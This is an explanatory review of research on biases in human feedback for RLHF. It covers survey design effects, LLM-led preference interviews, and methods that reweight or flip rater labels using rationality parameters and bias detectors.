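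None of the three rules removes a cognitive bias. They differ only in what they count, and the researchers set aside irrationality and attitudes to risk. A rater who mistakes length for accuracy could do so under any of them.

### Ratings as survey answers

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly a survey, because it gathers, filters and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system may produce. The argument is based on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters.

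They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research in several respects, including construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is meant to measure. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements. The resulting labels reflect the instructions as well as the raters' own views, so a developer who calls them "human preferences" claims too much. The critics discuss published practice and don't estimate how much better the labels would be if developers followed survey standards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, lists the effects of the interface and of repetitive labelling among its open questions.

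Even the stated purpose of the task can affect people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

Survey researchers have known for decades that wording and order affect answers. Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Such changes affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts, so raters' views on the tone of the rice answers should shift more with the wording than their views on the number of days.

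In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested five layouts of a labelling form. They randomly assigned 917 people to the five versions, which all covered the same 3,000 tweets. One version put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. Two put them on successive screens, in opposite orders. In the other two, people labelled all their tweets for one category and then went through them again for the other.

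People marked the fewest tweets on the single screen, where 51.6% of labels were for offensive language and 26.8% for hate speech. The figures were highest, at 59.0% for offensive language and 33.5% for hate speech, when people judged all their tweets for that category before starting the other. In those versions, people marked a category less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired or wanted to finish quickly.

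The layout also affected the language models the researchers trained on the labels. In detecting offensive tweets, models trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other versions. For hate speech, the single-screen labels didn't produce the worst models. Accuracy was measured against labels pooled from all five versions, so the experiment can't show which version is closest to the truth. The raters were also labelling tweets, and layout might affect choices between AI outputs differently.

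### Scores and side-by-side choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested how the answer format affects feedback on AI outputs. Human annotators scored responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Annotators also compared pairs of the same responses and could call them equal. In 58% of the 500 human comparisons, the result did not match the scores.

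That figure overstates how often the two formats favor opposite answers. If both rice answers score 6 but the rater chooses one when they appear side by side, that counts as a disagreement. Ties like this were probably common, because about 80% of responses scored above 4 and people often gave the top score of 7. Some of the disagreement would also occur within a single format. When a fourth annotator compared pairs that three others had already judged, the agreement rate was only 62.7%, counting a pair as half an agreement when just one side said "equal".

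Even so, annotators seem to notice different qualities in each format. Bansal and colleagues describe cases in which annotators gave the denser response a higher score but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two. If this holds generally, showing the two rice answers side by side would make it easier to notice that they give different numbers of days. But the evidence for this explanation is qualitative, and a direct comparison can also make a difference in length more obvious.

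The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks beat the original system by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model's picks beat it by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore see an advantage that another format wouldn't show. The team had too few human labels to train the reward models, so it used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show what happens when a reward model learns from people in each format.

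### Randomising the order

If raters favour the answer on the left, a developer can put each answer there half the time. Suppose the correct rice answer has an advantage of 0.85 and the left position adds 0.3. Raters pick the correct answer 76% of the time when it is on the left and 63% when it is on the right. The average is 69.7%, almost the same as the 70.1% expected without a position effect.

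Randomising position won't remove a length bias, because the longer answer is still longer whichever side it appears on. It also leaves each choice biased, which matters if the system asks someone a question only once and adapts to the answer. To address sequence effects, the developer also has to vary the order of the questions. This spreads the effects of tiredness across all the questions but doesn't reduce tiredness.

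*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests language models as judges, varying the order of the five-point list from which they choose a score. The researchers compared ten judgments spread evenly across rotated and reversed versions of the list with ten made using the usual order. Balancing the order improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for models with a strong position bias. The other four cases were inconclusive. Human raters may have less to gain, since the annotators in *Cheems* had no clear position bias.

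### Letting raters decline to choose

An "about equal" button and a "can't tell" button collect different information. The first means the rater has compared the answers and found little difference, which is evidence of a small reward gap. The second means the rater doesn't know which answer is better, perhaps because they can't check a fact.

Developers often discard both. Bansal and colleagues dropped the "equal" answers before training on comparisons, saying that a reward model can't learn from them. But the usual loss can include ties if the developer counts each one as half a choice for each answer, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. This pushes the two scores together, while dropping ties exaggerates the gap between them. If 40 raters pick A, 20 pick B and 40 say "equal", dropping the ties leaves a ratio of 2 to 1 and a gap of 0.69. Splitting them gives 60 to 40 and a gap of 0.41.

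Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers. In the main training experiment, this removed 27 of 500 answers in the control group, 9 in the regret group and 3 in the partial-return group. A clear rule apparently made people more willing to choose. That helps only if the rule fits what they care about, since a rater can apply a rule confidently without having a view of their own.

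### Repeating questions

Several teams have repeated questions about AI outputs to check whether raters are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the chatbot reply they would rather receive. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first rated the reply "slightly better" and 74% (34 of 46) for the rest. The researchers then tested models only on pairs in which people had rated one reply "much better".

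That makes the test labels more reliable but removes the close calls, where raters need the most help. It also keeps the judgments of raters who consistently favor longer responses.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later repeated some pairs in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This standard is lenient, since two scores picked at random from the scale would meet it 52% of the time, but the annotators met it every time. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check whether annotators were reading them. Both checks use new judgments, so choice blindness doesn't undermine them the way it undermines asking annotators to confirm an earlier choice.

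### Criteria, time and the opposite view

Other techniques are meant to change how the rater thinks before the answer is final. A designer could ask raters to state their criteria before they see the options. Someone who writes "correct number of days first, then brevity" will find it harder to decide afterwards that thoroughness mattered most.

In a 2005 hiring experiment by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants tended to adjust their idea of what makes a good police chief to suit a male applicant, but not if they had committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex. Unlike an employer, a person rating chatbot answers often can't foresee what will matter. They may not realise that a warning about reheating rice is important until one of the answers mentions it. The designer could let raters revise their criteria, and record both versions.

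Extra time helps if the rater uses it to check a fact. It may help less when there is nothing to check, and the regret training suggests that a demanding calculation can tire people. None of the experiments on AI outputs described above varied how long raters had to think, so they can't show how much extra time is worth paying for. A developer could find out by imposing a short delay on a random half of the questions and including some pairs with a known correct answer.

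A consider-the-opposite prompt asks people to imagine that the evidence pointed the other way. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder. Students tended to find fault with the study that contradicted their view. Urging them to be fair did little to reduce this bias, but it decreased when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had been reversed.

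For the rice question, the prompt could be "Would you still trust this answer if it were two sentences long?" This applies an idea tested on policy arguments to a different kind of task. The wording also names the suspected bias, so it could push raters towards short answers, much as telling people to focus on one feature can make them neglect the others. A more neutral approach would be to ask raters for one reason why the other answer might be better.

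If the prompt appears only when a rater picks the long answer, the rater may conclude that the developer wants the short one. An interactive system that shows the prompt only after a rater has made nine long choices out of ten would give the same impression. Showing it after a random share of all choices avoids this and lets the developer compare raters' answers with and without the prompt.

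## Letting a language model interview the person

A designer can plan to ask raters why the other answer might be better, but has to write that question before hearing what they think. A language model can read each reply and write the next question to suit it. The developer then uses the interview transcript alongside the rater's clicks or in place of them.

### A short interview

Suppose a developer wants to know how Maya, a user, likes a chatbot to answer cooking questions. The interviewing model asks what makes an answer good, and she says it should be short. The model then asks when, if ever, she would want a longer one. She says she often cooks for her father, who has a weak immune system, so she would want to hear about anything that might make him ill. The model asks whether that includes very unlikely risks, and she says it doesn't.

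The model condenses the transcript into a specification: answer in two or three sentences, but add a warning when there is a realistic risk of illness. To turn this into a reward model, the developer gives a language model the specification and a new answer, asks for the probability that Maya would approve, and uses that probability as the score.

If Maya had only compared answers of different lengths, her clicks might have shown that she preferred short ones but nothing about her father. The second question made her look for exceptions to her rule. We can't tell from the transcript whether she had held this view all along and forgotten to mention it, or formed it during the interview.

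### Five-minute interviews

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE). The researchers tested three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine. It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health. Or it could ask an open question, such as what hobbies the person has and why they like them. In early trials the researchers also let people chat freely with the model, but the model repeated itself or lost track of the task, so they limited each interview to one kind of question.

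The researchers registered their experiments and analyses in advance and recruited 388 people, with 19 to 31 in each combination of method and task. GPT-4 asked some participants questions for five minutes. They then judged a fixed set of test cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to predict their judgments. Other participants spent up to five minutes writing a prompt that described what they wanted. In the article task, two further groups labelled real articles, which the software picked at random for one group and from 15 clusters for the other, to cover a range of subjects.

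The main measure was the probability GPT-4 gave the participant's actual judgment. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers tracked how much this score had risen by each minute and took the area under the curve, which favours fast methods. An interview that raises the score by 0.10 in the first minute and no further has an area of 0.45 over five minutes, while one that raises it by 0.10 steadily over the five minutes has an area of 0.25.

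| Task | Test cases | Compared with | Result for open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which articles a person would read | 16 | Written prompts and both kinds of labelled articles | Significantly better |
| Predict when a person thinks stealing bread is acceptable | 28 | Written prompts | No significant difference |
| Predict which email addresses a person thinks look valid | 54 | Written prompts | Significantly better |

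The email result is partly due to how badly the prompts worked. They left GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than when it had no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Only the invented examples significantly improved the email predictions compared with having no information. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to a later model, GPT-4o, open questions kept their advantage for articles but did less well for email addresses. In all three tasks, the interviews' advantage was often smaller and not significant at the end of the five minutes, because their predictions were good early and then levelled off.

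Participants generally found interviews less demanding than writing a prompt, or about as demanding. People who wrote prompts overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, they rated their coverage of their reading tastes at 5.3 on average before they saw the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread scenarios, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

### A conversation about respect

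*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that builds reflection into the interview and learns what one person means by a value such as respect. In the first study, 21 participants watched clips of a character moving around a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. The character could pick apples or collect garbage in its own orchard or in someone else's, and participants judged whether it behaved respectfully.

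The system sorts more than 1,000 clips into clusters of similar behaviour and shows one typical clip from each. The participant says whether the character was respectful and explains why in one to three sentences. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then guesses which feature the participant is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also lists features the participant could consider, such as whether the character helps to pick up garbage. The participant confirms or corrects the guess, and can judge the first clips again.

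The system puts all these replies into a language model's prompt and has the model label other clips as respectful or not. It then asks the participant to explain the clip whose label is least certain, a simpler rule than maximising information gain. For example, it would choose a clip with label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 over one with 0.99 and 0.01. The system adds the new explanation to the prompt. The finished reward model gives a clip 1 if it fits the participant's idea of respect and 0 if it doesn't.

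The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average. Each participant then labelled 50 clips, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 of them. The models' balanced accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 59% for a version that used only what participants had said before the reflection step. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 5 to 13 points. A neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels also reached 59%. A single network trained on everyone's labels got 48%, no better than guessing, because participants disagreed about what respect involved. They used 12 features in total, and only two participants relied on the same set.

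In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in an unavoidable accident. The full system predicted 65% of their choices, and the version without reflection predicted 53%. Networks trained on 30 labels per person, with a list of features for each accident, did better, reaching 79% when each participant had a separate network and 77% when all participants shared one. But participants agreed with each other more than in the first study, and the interviews used only six examples per person, so interviews may still be worthwhile when labels are scarce and people's views differ widely.

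Neither study isolates the effect of reflection. The full system had more replies, including those about the uncertain clips, and this extra information could account for some of the gain. In the second study, only one participant reassessed the early examples, yet the average gain was 12 points.

Participants labelled the test clips after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Their early explanations would therefore describe a definition they had dropped. A reward model based on those explanations would do worse on the test even if the new definition came entirely from the system. If participants had also labelled the same clips before the dialogue, the researchers could have measured how much each person's labels changed.

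### Interviewers trained on simulated people

Language models still seldom ask clarifying questions in practice, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). Teaching them to ask takes many conversations, so researchers often replace the person with a second language model that answers from a written profile.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of a person's taste in films. Their software removes one fact at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and writes a question that would recover each one. It might first remove the person's favourite directors and later their favourite genres. A smaller model then learns to ask the questions in the opposite order, starting with genres and working towards directors. This training made the model better at reconstructing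 the profiles of simulated users.

*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) also teaches the interviewer which conversations to avoid. For each task, the interviewer holds ten conversations with a simulated user, and another model that can see the user's profile writes an ideal response. The software then trains the interviewer towards the conversation that makes this response most likely and away from the one that makes it least likely. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement on standard tasks, as judged by GPT-4.

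*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tests how well models find preferences that a simulated user doesn't volunteer. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. In one case, a user who wanted restaurants in Mumbai avoided spicy food but didn't say so. GPT-4o-mini found this out in three questions, by asking about cuisine and style of restaurant and then about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions, regional dishes and festivals, and found out only with its fifth question. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

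These results show that a model can find a preference that already exists. The simulated users have fixed preferences and instructions to answer truthfully from them. Those in the film study say "I don't know" when their profile contains no answer, whereas real people often give an opinion even when they have none. Leading questions also can't change a simulated user's preferences, so these tests can't show whether an interviewer changes what real people want.

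Li and colleagues checked how well simulated users could substitute for their human participants. In the article and email tasks, methods that worked better with simulated users also tended to work better with people. This was not true in the moral task, where people are most likely to be working out their views as they answer.

### Later studies with people

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied software that generates a small app on request, such as a planner or a study guide. Making such an app requires many decisions that the user never mentioned. Their system marks some of these decisions and invites the user to make them, for example by highlighting an assumed weekly budget or showing a rough sketch before the finished version. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. They acted on 139 of the 330 marks, and said that 63% of the 169 preferences they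 rated had occurred to them only when they saw the mark.

Showing people something finished can have the opposite effect. In an earlier study by the same team, ten people reviewed polished apps, and one said that after seeing a design his "thinking converged on it". Similarly, showing Maya one well-written sample answer could stop her from imagining a different one, while showing her a few rough alternatives might help her imagine others.

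Questions can also make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with a language model that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. Some of the model's recommendations broke a condition the user had stated. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, including its errors. They were more likely to accept an error if it concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about. After telling the interviewer about her father, Maya might assume that the chatbot had dealt with the risk and approve an answer with no warning. A developer who takes her satisfaction as proof that the interview worked could reward that answer.

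In a pilot for *AInterviewer* (2026), 40 people had a chat interview with either a trained human interviewer or a language model. The model got through more questions because it wrote them faster. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific, averaging 3.8 compared with 3.5 for the model, but the difference wasn't significant. Participants knew which kind of interviewer they had. *Can AI interview?* (2026), a larger comparison in which participants also knew, warns that this knowledge may affect how much people disclose and how hard they try.

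### Biases that conversation can reduce or add

The evidence that interviews reduce omissions is fairly good. People who wrote prompts discovered that they had left things out, and open questions led to better predictions about articles. Interviews can also raise things people hadn't considered, as when GPT-4 Turbo mentioned garbage to someone who had been thinking only about boundaries. Having to explain a judgment might also discourage hasty answers. Blair and colleagues suggest that their dialogue encourages slower, more deliberate thinking, but they didn't measure this separately.

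An interview is less useful against a bias that people don't know they have. A rater who is swayed by length may sincerely say that only accuracy matters, so the developer would still need to have raters compare responses that differ only in length.

Interviews can also introduce biases, for example through leading questions. If the model had asked Maya, "You'd want a warning if the food could make someone ill, wouldn't you?", she would probably have said yes, as almost anyone would. Her answer would have revealed little about her in particular, but the specification would now call for warnings. The model instead asked when she might want a longer answer, which left her to supply the reason.

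A model can also steer the conversation by repeatedly returning to one topic. In one of Li and colleagues' trials with a different model, Mixtral, a participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. A list of suggested features can have a similar effect, because a feature that isn't on the list may never come up.

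People may also go along with the interviewer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists the effect of an interviewer's humour, small talk and affirmation among its open research questions. If the model praises Maya's concern for her father, she may emphasize it more than she otherwise would. If she agrees with the model's summary of her views, that is weak evidence that the summary is right, since most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment didn't object when the screen misreported their choice.

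### Finding a preference or creating one

The more serious objection is that the interviewer helps to create the preference it is supposed to find. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that elicitation always intervenes in how preferences form. Accurate predictions don't rule this out, because an interviewer that persuaded everyone that respect is mainly about garbage could then predict their judgments very well. A developer who trained an interviewer on real people by rewarding it for predicting their later choices would reward that kind of persuasion as well as good questions.

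Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who did so after writing a prompt. They saw no shift. But the moral task compared 91 people with 30, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points for a scenario that divided opinion evenly. Changes in opposite directions would also have cancelled out, as they did in the harm ratings for the app-security prompts. And people who wrote a prompt spent five minutes reflecting as they did so, so no group simply gave its first reaction.

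Defenders of interviews can reply that people often have no finished preference to protect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) criticises other methods for assuming that people have direct access to their preferences in unfamiliar situations, and uses guided reflection to help them turn general values into concrete ones. Maya's second answer seems better than her first by her own standards, because she cared about her father's health before the interview began. Avoiding interviews wouldn't remove influence, because the layout of a labelling form also changes what people say.

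This reply is convincing when the interview connects a new case to something the person already cares about, but it doesn't show that every change is an improvement. Participants in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) reported that the interviews gave them a clearer understanding of their taste in images, but they might well have said the same if the interviews had given them a new taste.

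Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose limits on it. One, reflective endorsement, requires that people still support what happened when they judge it by their later preferences. This test would catch an interview that people come to regret. But successful manipulation could pass it, because the manipulation would have produced those later preferences. Kanwal and Tran also want separate bounds against manipulation. They discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. They object that this rule would often require the system to do nothing.

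### A test

A researcher could use the orchard task to separate the effect of reflection from the effect of the model's suggestions. Participants would first judge a set of clips. Two groups would then have interviews that differed only in the feature the model suggested, which would be garbage for one group and taking a neighbour's apples for the other. A third group would spend the same time explaining their judgments without any suggestions. Everyone would then judge the clips again.

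Suppose the character stays in its own orchard but leaves garbage there. Before the interviews, about half of the people in each of the three groups call this disrespectful. Afterward, 70% of the garbage group and 40% of the apples group do. The suggestions have clearly affected people's judgments, but perhaps only because each group has considered only half of the issue. The researcher therefore gives everyone both sets of suggestions, asks for the best argument for and against each feature, and has them judge the clips again a week later, without the interviewer.

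If further thought brings both groups to around 55%, the gap came from incomplete reflection. If they stay at 70% and 40%, the first interview largely decided the result, and a developer couldn't claim that either figure was what people had wanted all along. The researcher should also check individual answers, in case opposite changes have cancelled out.

The researcher would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 40%. For a gap between 60% and 50%, each group would need almost 390 people, more than 12 times the size of the largest GATE group. Even a large study would miss a slant shared by both interviews. If neither interview mentioned whether the character blocked its neighbours' way, both groups could overlook this and agree for that reason.

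## Correcting biased answers after they are given

If the raters have moved on to other work by the time a developer suspects a bias, the developer can no longer reword the questions or interview them, but can still decide how much each stored answer should count. Developers usually do this by changing beta, the rationality parameter, for a whole type of feedback, for one rater or for a single answer.

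### Fitting beta to each type of feedback

People can teach a system by comparing two options, by demonstrating what they want, or by stopping the system when it goes wrong. Someone who compares routes reliably may demonstrate one badly because the controls are awkward, so a single beta is unlikely to suit both types of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted a separate beta to each of the three types.

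To measure beta, the researchers specified how many points each colour of square on a grid was worth, collected feedback on routes across the grid, and found the beta that made this feedback most probable. The software then used the fitted beta to interpret feedback about unknown rewards. When simulated people were very unreliable, this worked significantly better than the usual beta of 1 and about as well as using the true beta.

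Overestimating beta did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that a person values A over B by 1 point and that the person values B over A by 1 point. The person values A more but picks B by mistake. After this one answer, the software assigns the wrong hypothesis a probability of 73% if it assumes a beta of 1, and over 99% if it assumes a beta of 5. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who are unsure of beta to choose a low value.

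Underestimating how reliable people are can still lead the software to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In the simulations, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less when they were reliable. Software that assumed a beta (the measure of reliability) of 1 for both chose its questions poorly when the true beta was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations.

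The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. A fitted beta helped with people who were short-sighted or who cared too much about the most intense moment of a route, but not with over-optimistic people. For them, the best-fitting beta changed from one set of rewards to another, so a value fitted to known rewards worked poorly for unknown ones. Even where fitting helped, software given the actual bias often did much better.

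In a study with seven people, the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting beta improved what the software learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It was especially helpful when the software could choose which type of feedback to request. For calibration questions, it is easy to tell someone that red squares are worth 3 points, but a rater of chatbot answers would have to adopt an unfamiliar set of values, and might make different mistakes when judging by their own.

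### Stated confidence and signs of difficulty

A developer can also set a separate beta for each click, for instance by asking raters how sure they are. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, seven annotators compared videos and said whether the better one was slightly, clearly or much better. They used these labels very differently, and the differences didn't depend on which videos they preferred. A developer who counted "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better" would give more influence to people who choose "much better" more often. Comparing each label with the same person's other labels would reduce this problem.

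Stated confidence is most useful against random errors. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that a 10-percentage-point increase in wrong labels can lower a trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points, and that filtering by confidence helps with certain types of noise. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) weights labels by the confidence of the small language model that produces them, which doesn't indicate how sure a person would be. Neither kind of confidence rules out bias, since a rater who trusts an assertive tone may feel very sure of the wrong answer.

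*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the standard preference model according to how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what they really value. The adjustment uses signs of difficulty, such as the time a rater spends, their clicks, and a model's prediction of how hard the question is. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

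Suppose raters choose the accurate answer in 40 of 100 comparisons about obscure facts, and in 80 of 100 about facts most people know. If every choice counts equally, the accurate answer wins 60% of the time. If choices about obscure facts count a fifth as much, it wins 88 of 120 weighted votes, or 73%. A reward model trained on all the comparisons together will then give more credit to accuracy. But on the obscure facts, inaccurate answers still lead by 60 to 40, because the lower weight also applies to the raters who chose correctly. Response time is also an ambiguous signal, since a quick choice may mean that the question was easy or that the rater didn't read it.

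### Using a language model to detect bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, avoids discounting the correct answers to a hard question by judging the option that the rater chose. A language model, the bias detector, estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The developer then calculates:

beta = logistic(k × (threshold − D))

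When D equals the threshold, beta is 0.5. The number k determines how sharply beta falls as D rises. If k is 10 and the threshold is 0.5, a click with a D of 0.8 gets a beta of about 0.05, and one with a D of 0.2 gets about 0.95.

Suppose four people answer the Linda question. Three choose "feminist bank teller", with a D of 0.8 each, and one chooses "bank teller", with a D of 0.2. When the two options have equal scores, each click's push is proportional to its beta. The three biased clicks push with a combined strength of 0.14 and the sound one with 0.95, so "bank teller" wins. It would take more than 20 biased clicks to outweigh the sound one.

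With a beta of 1 for everyone, the fitted reward model would score "feminist bank teller" 1.10 points higher than "bank teller". With the adjusted betas, it scores "bank teller" about 2.6 points higher. This ranking is correct, but the size of the gap comes largely from the choice of k and threshold, so it doesn't show how strongly people prefer the answer.

In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues used a k of 30 and a threshold of 0.40. With these values, a click with a D of 0.8 gets a beta of about 0.000006, which practically deletes it.

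### Results with simulated biased labels

The main dataset, CogBias, contained about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each case to the most biased option and the least biased one, which they treated as correct. They then simulated the raters by creating three labels for the biased option and one for the correct option on each question in the main test.

The detector, a small language model called Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given both options and estimated which was more biased. The researchers repeated this with the options in the opposite order, to offset any tendency to favor the first or second option, and combined the results. They then trained a reward model with the adjusted betas, used it to train Mistral-7B, and had Mistral-7B answer 2,900 new questions by choosing A or B.

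Before any of this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% correctly. The table shows its accuracy after training on different mixtures of labels.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Beta fixed at 1 | Beta adjusted for each click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of beta did no better when biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with adjusted betas. The training didn't significantly change Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

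The researchers also used BRU, a set of 205 questions on eight biases, with ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as the detector. Only 21 questions remained for the final test. The adjusted model answered 49.2% correctly, compared with about 9% to 10% for fixed betas. Its lead of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

On BRU, the researchers also tried a version that based beta on the question alone, not the option the rater chose. It scored 9.4%, compared with 54.6% for a version based on the chosen option. When three of the four labels for every question are wrong, giving all four the same beta leaves the wrong answer with a three-to-one majority. Fixed betas failed in both datasets for the same reason. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can shift the balance between labels, but a fixed beta was a weak baseline.

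Comparing the adjusted model with the untrained one is a more demanding test, but part of the adjusted model's gain may have come from learning the answer format, because the training gave a bonus for any answer that the software could read as A or B.

### How much the raters contributed

In the row with equal numbers of correct and biased labels, the labels for each question cancelled out, so they contained no information about which option was correct. Accuracy still reached 82.7%, close to the 82.2% of validation pairs in which the detector identified the more biased option, so the useful information must have come from the detector. Adding more biased labels lowered the accuracy.

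Horter and colleagues didn't train a model on the detector's choices alone, without simulated raters. If such a model performed as well, their method would amount to replacing the raters' judgment with a language model's on these questions. That may be acceptable for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but it is harder to justify when raters have values that the detector has no information about. In response to the charge of paternalism, the researchers say they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally.

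The benefit also depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 points compared with fixed-beta training. For the four types below 55%, it improved by at most 1 point. The researchers also added random errors to the detector's scores and found that the adjusted betas still did more good than harm on average when the detector's accuracy fell to 57%. For this check, they recalculated the betas but did not train new models.

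The researchers used known correct answers at two stages. They chose the values of k and the threshold that best separated correct choices from biased ones. They also checked the CogBias detector on 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed its scores for any type on which they were systematically backwards. A developer with ordinary chatbot ratings would need similar examples, and would have to know which type of bias each question was likely to trigger.

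Real raters may also be harder to correct than simulated ones. Each simulated comparison paired an option chosen to be biased with one chosen to be sound. In real data, the long answer about rice may contain both padding and a useful warning. Language models also pick up human biases during training, so the same padding may mislead the detector. Horter and colleagues expect that a model can learn to recognise a bias even if it can't avoid it. There is limited evidence that the correction carries over to new data. The BRU-trained model scored 44.3% on anchoring questions from CogBias, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

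### When nearly everyone makes the same mistake

Giving a wrong label less weight does not reverse it. If all four people choose "feminist bank teller", every click trains the reward model toward the wrong answer, however high D is. A low beta only weakens this effect, so the model has to learn the right answer from other questions. If the detector misses the bias and gives each click a D of 0.2, the four clicks count almost in full.

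Weighting answers by agreement can amplify a bias that most raters share. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. This helps when a few people are careless. But 85% of the students in the Linda study agreed on the wrong answer, so that comparison would count for more than one where 60% chose correctly. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the chance that each label is correct, and acknowledges that people may disagree because their values differ. A method that fits one common ranking can treat a minority view as an error.

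*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows a rater's beta to fall below zero, which reverses that person's labels. With a beta of −1 and a reward gap of 2 in favour of A, the rater picks A only 12% of the time, so choosing B is evidence for A. The software learns the rewards and each rater's beta together. In artificial tests where most raters were reliable, it found the right direction about 99% of the time.

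The method needs a reliable majority of raters because reversing every reward and every beta leaves all the predictions unchanged. If seven of ten raters follow a bias, the software may reverse the answers of the three who are right. Using a single number per rater also works better for raters who always choose the wrong answer than for raters with a length bias, who choose correctly whenever the better answer is also the longer one.

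For each comparison, Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the chance that something reversed the rater's real preference. Suppose A is better by 2 points and this chance is 80%. Raters then pick A about 27% of the time, and software that accounts for the reversals can still infer that A is better. But raters would also pick A 27% of the time if they preferred B by about 1 point and made only random errors, so their choices on that comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

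### Asking again

A developer who can still reach the raters could ask them a follow-up question when D is high. For the rice answers, the developer might show raters the official storage advice and ask them to choose again. Unlike applying positive weights, this can produce a correct label where there was none.

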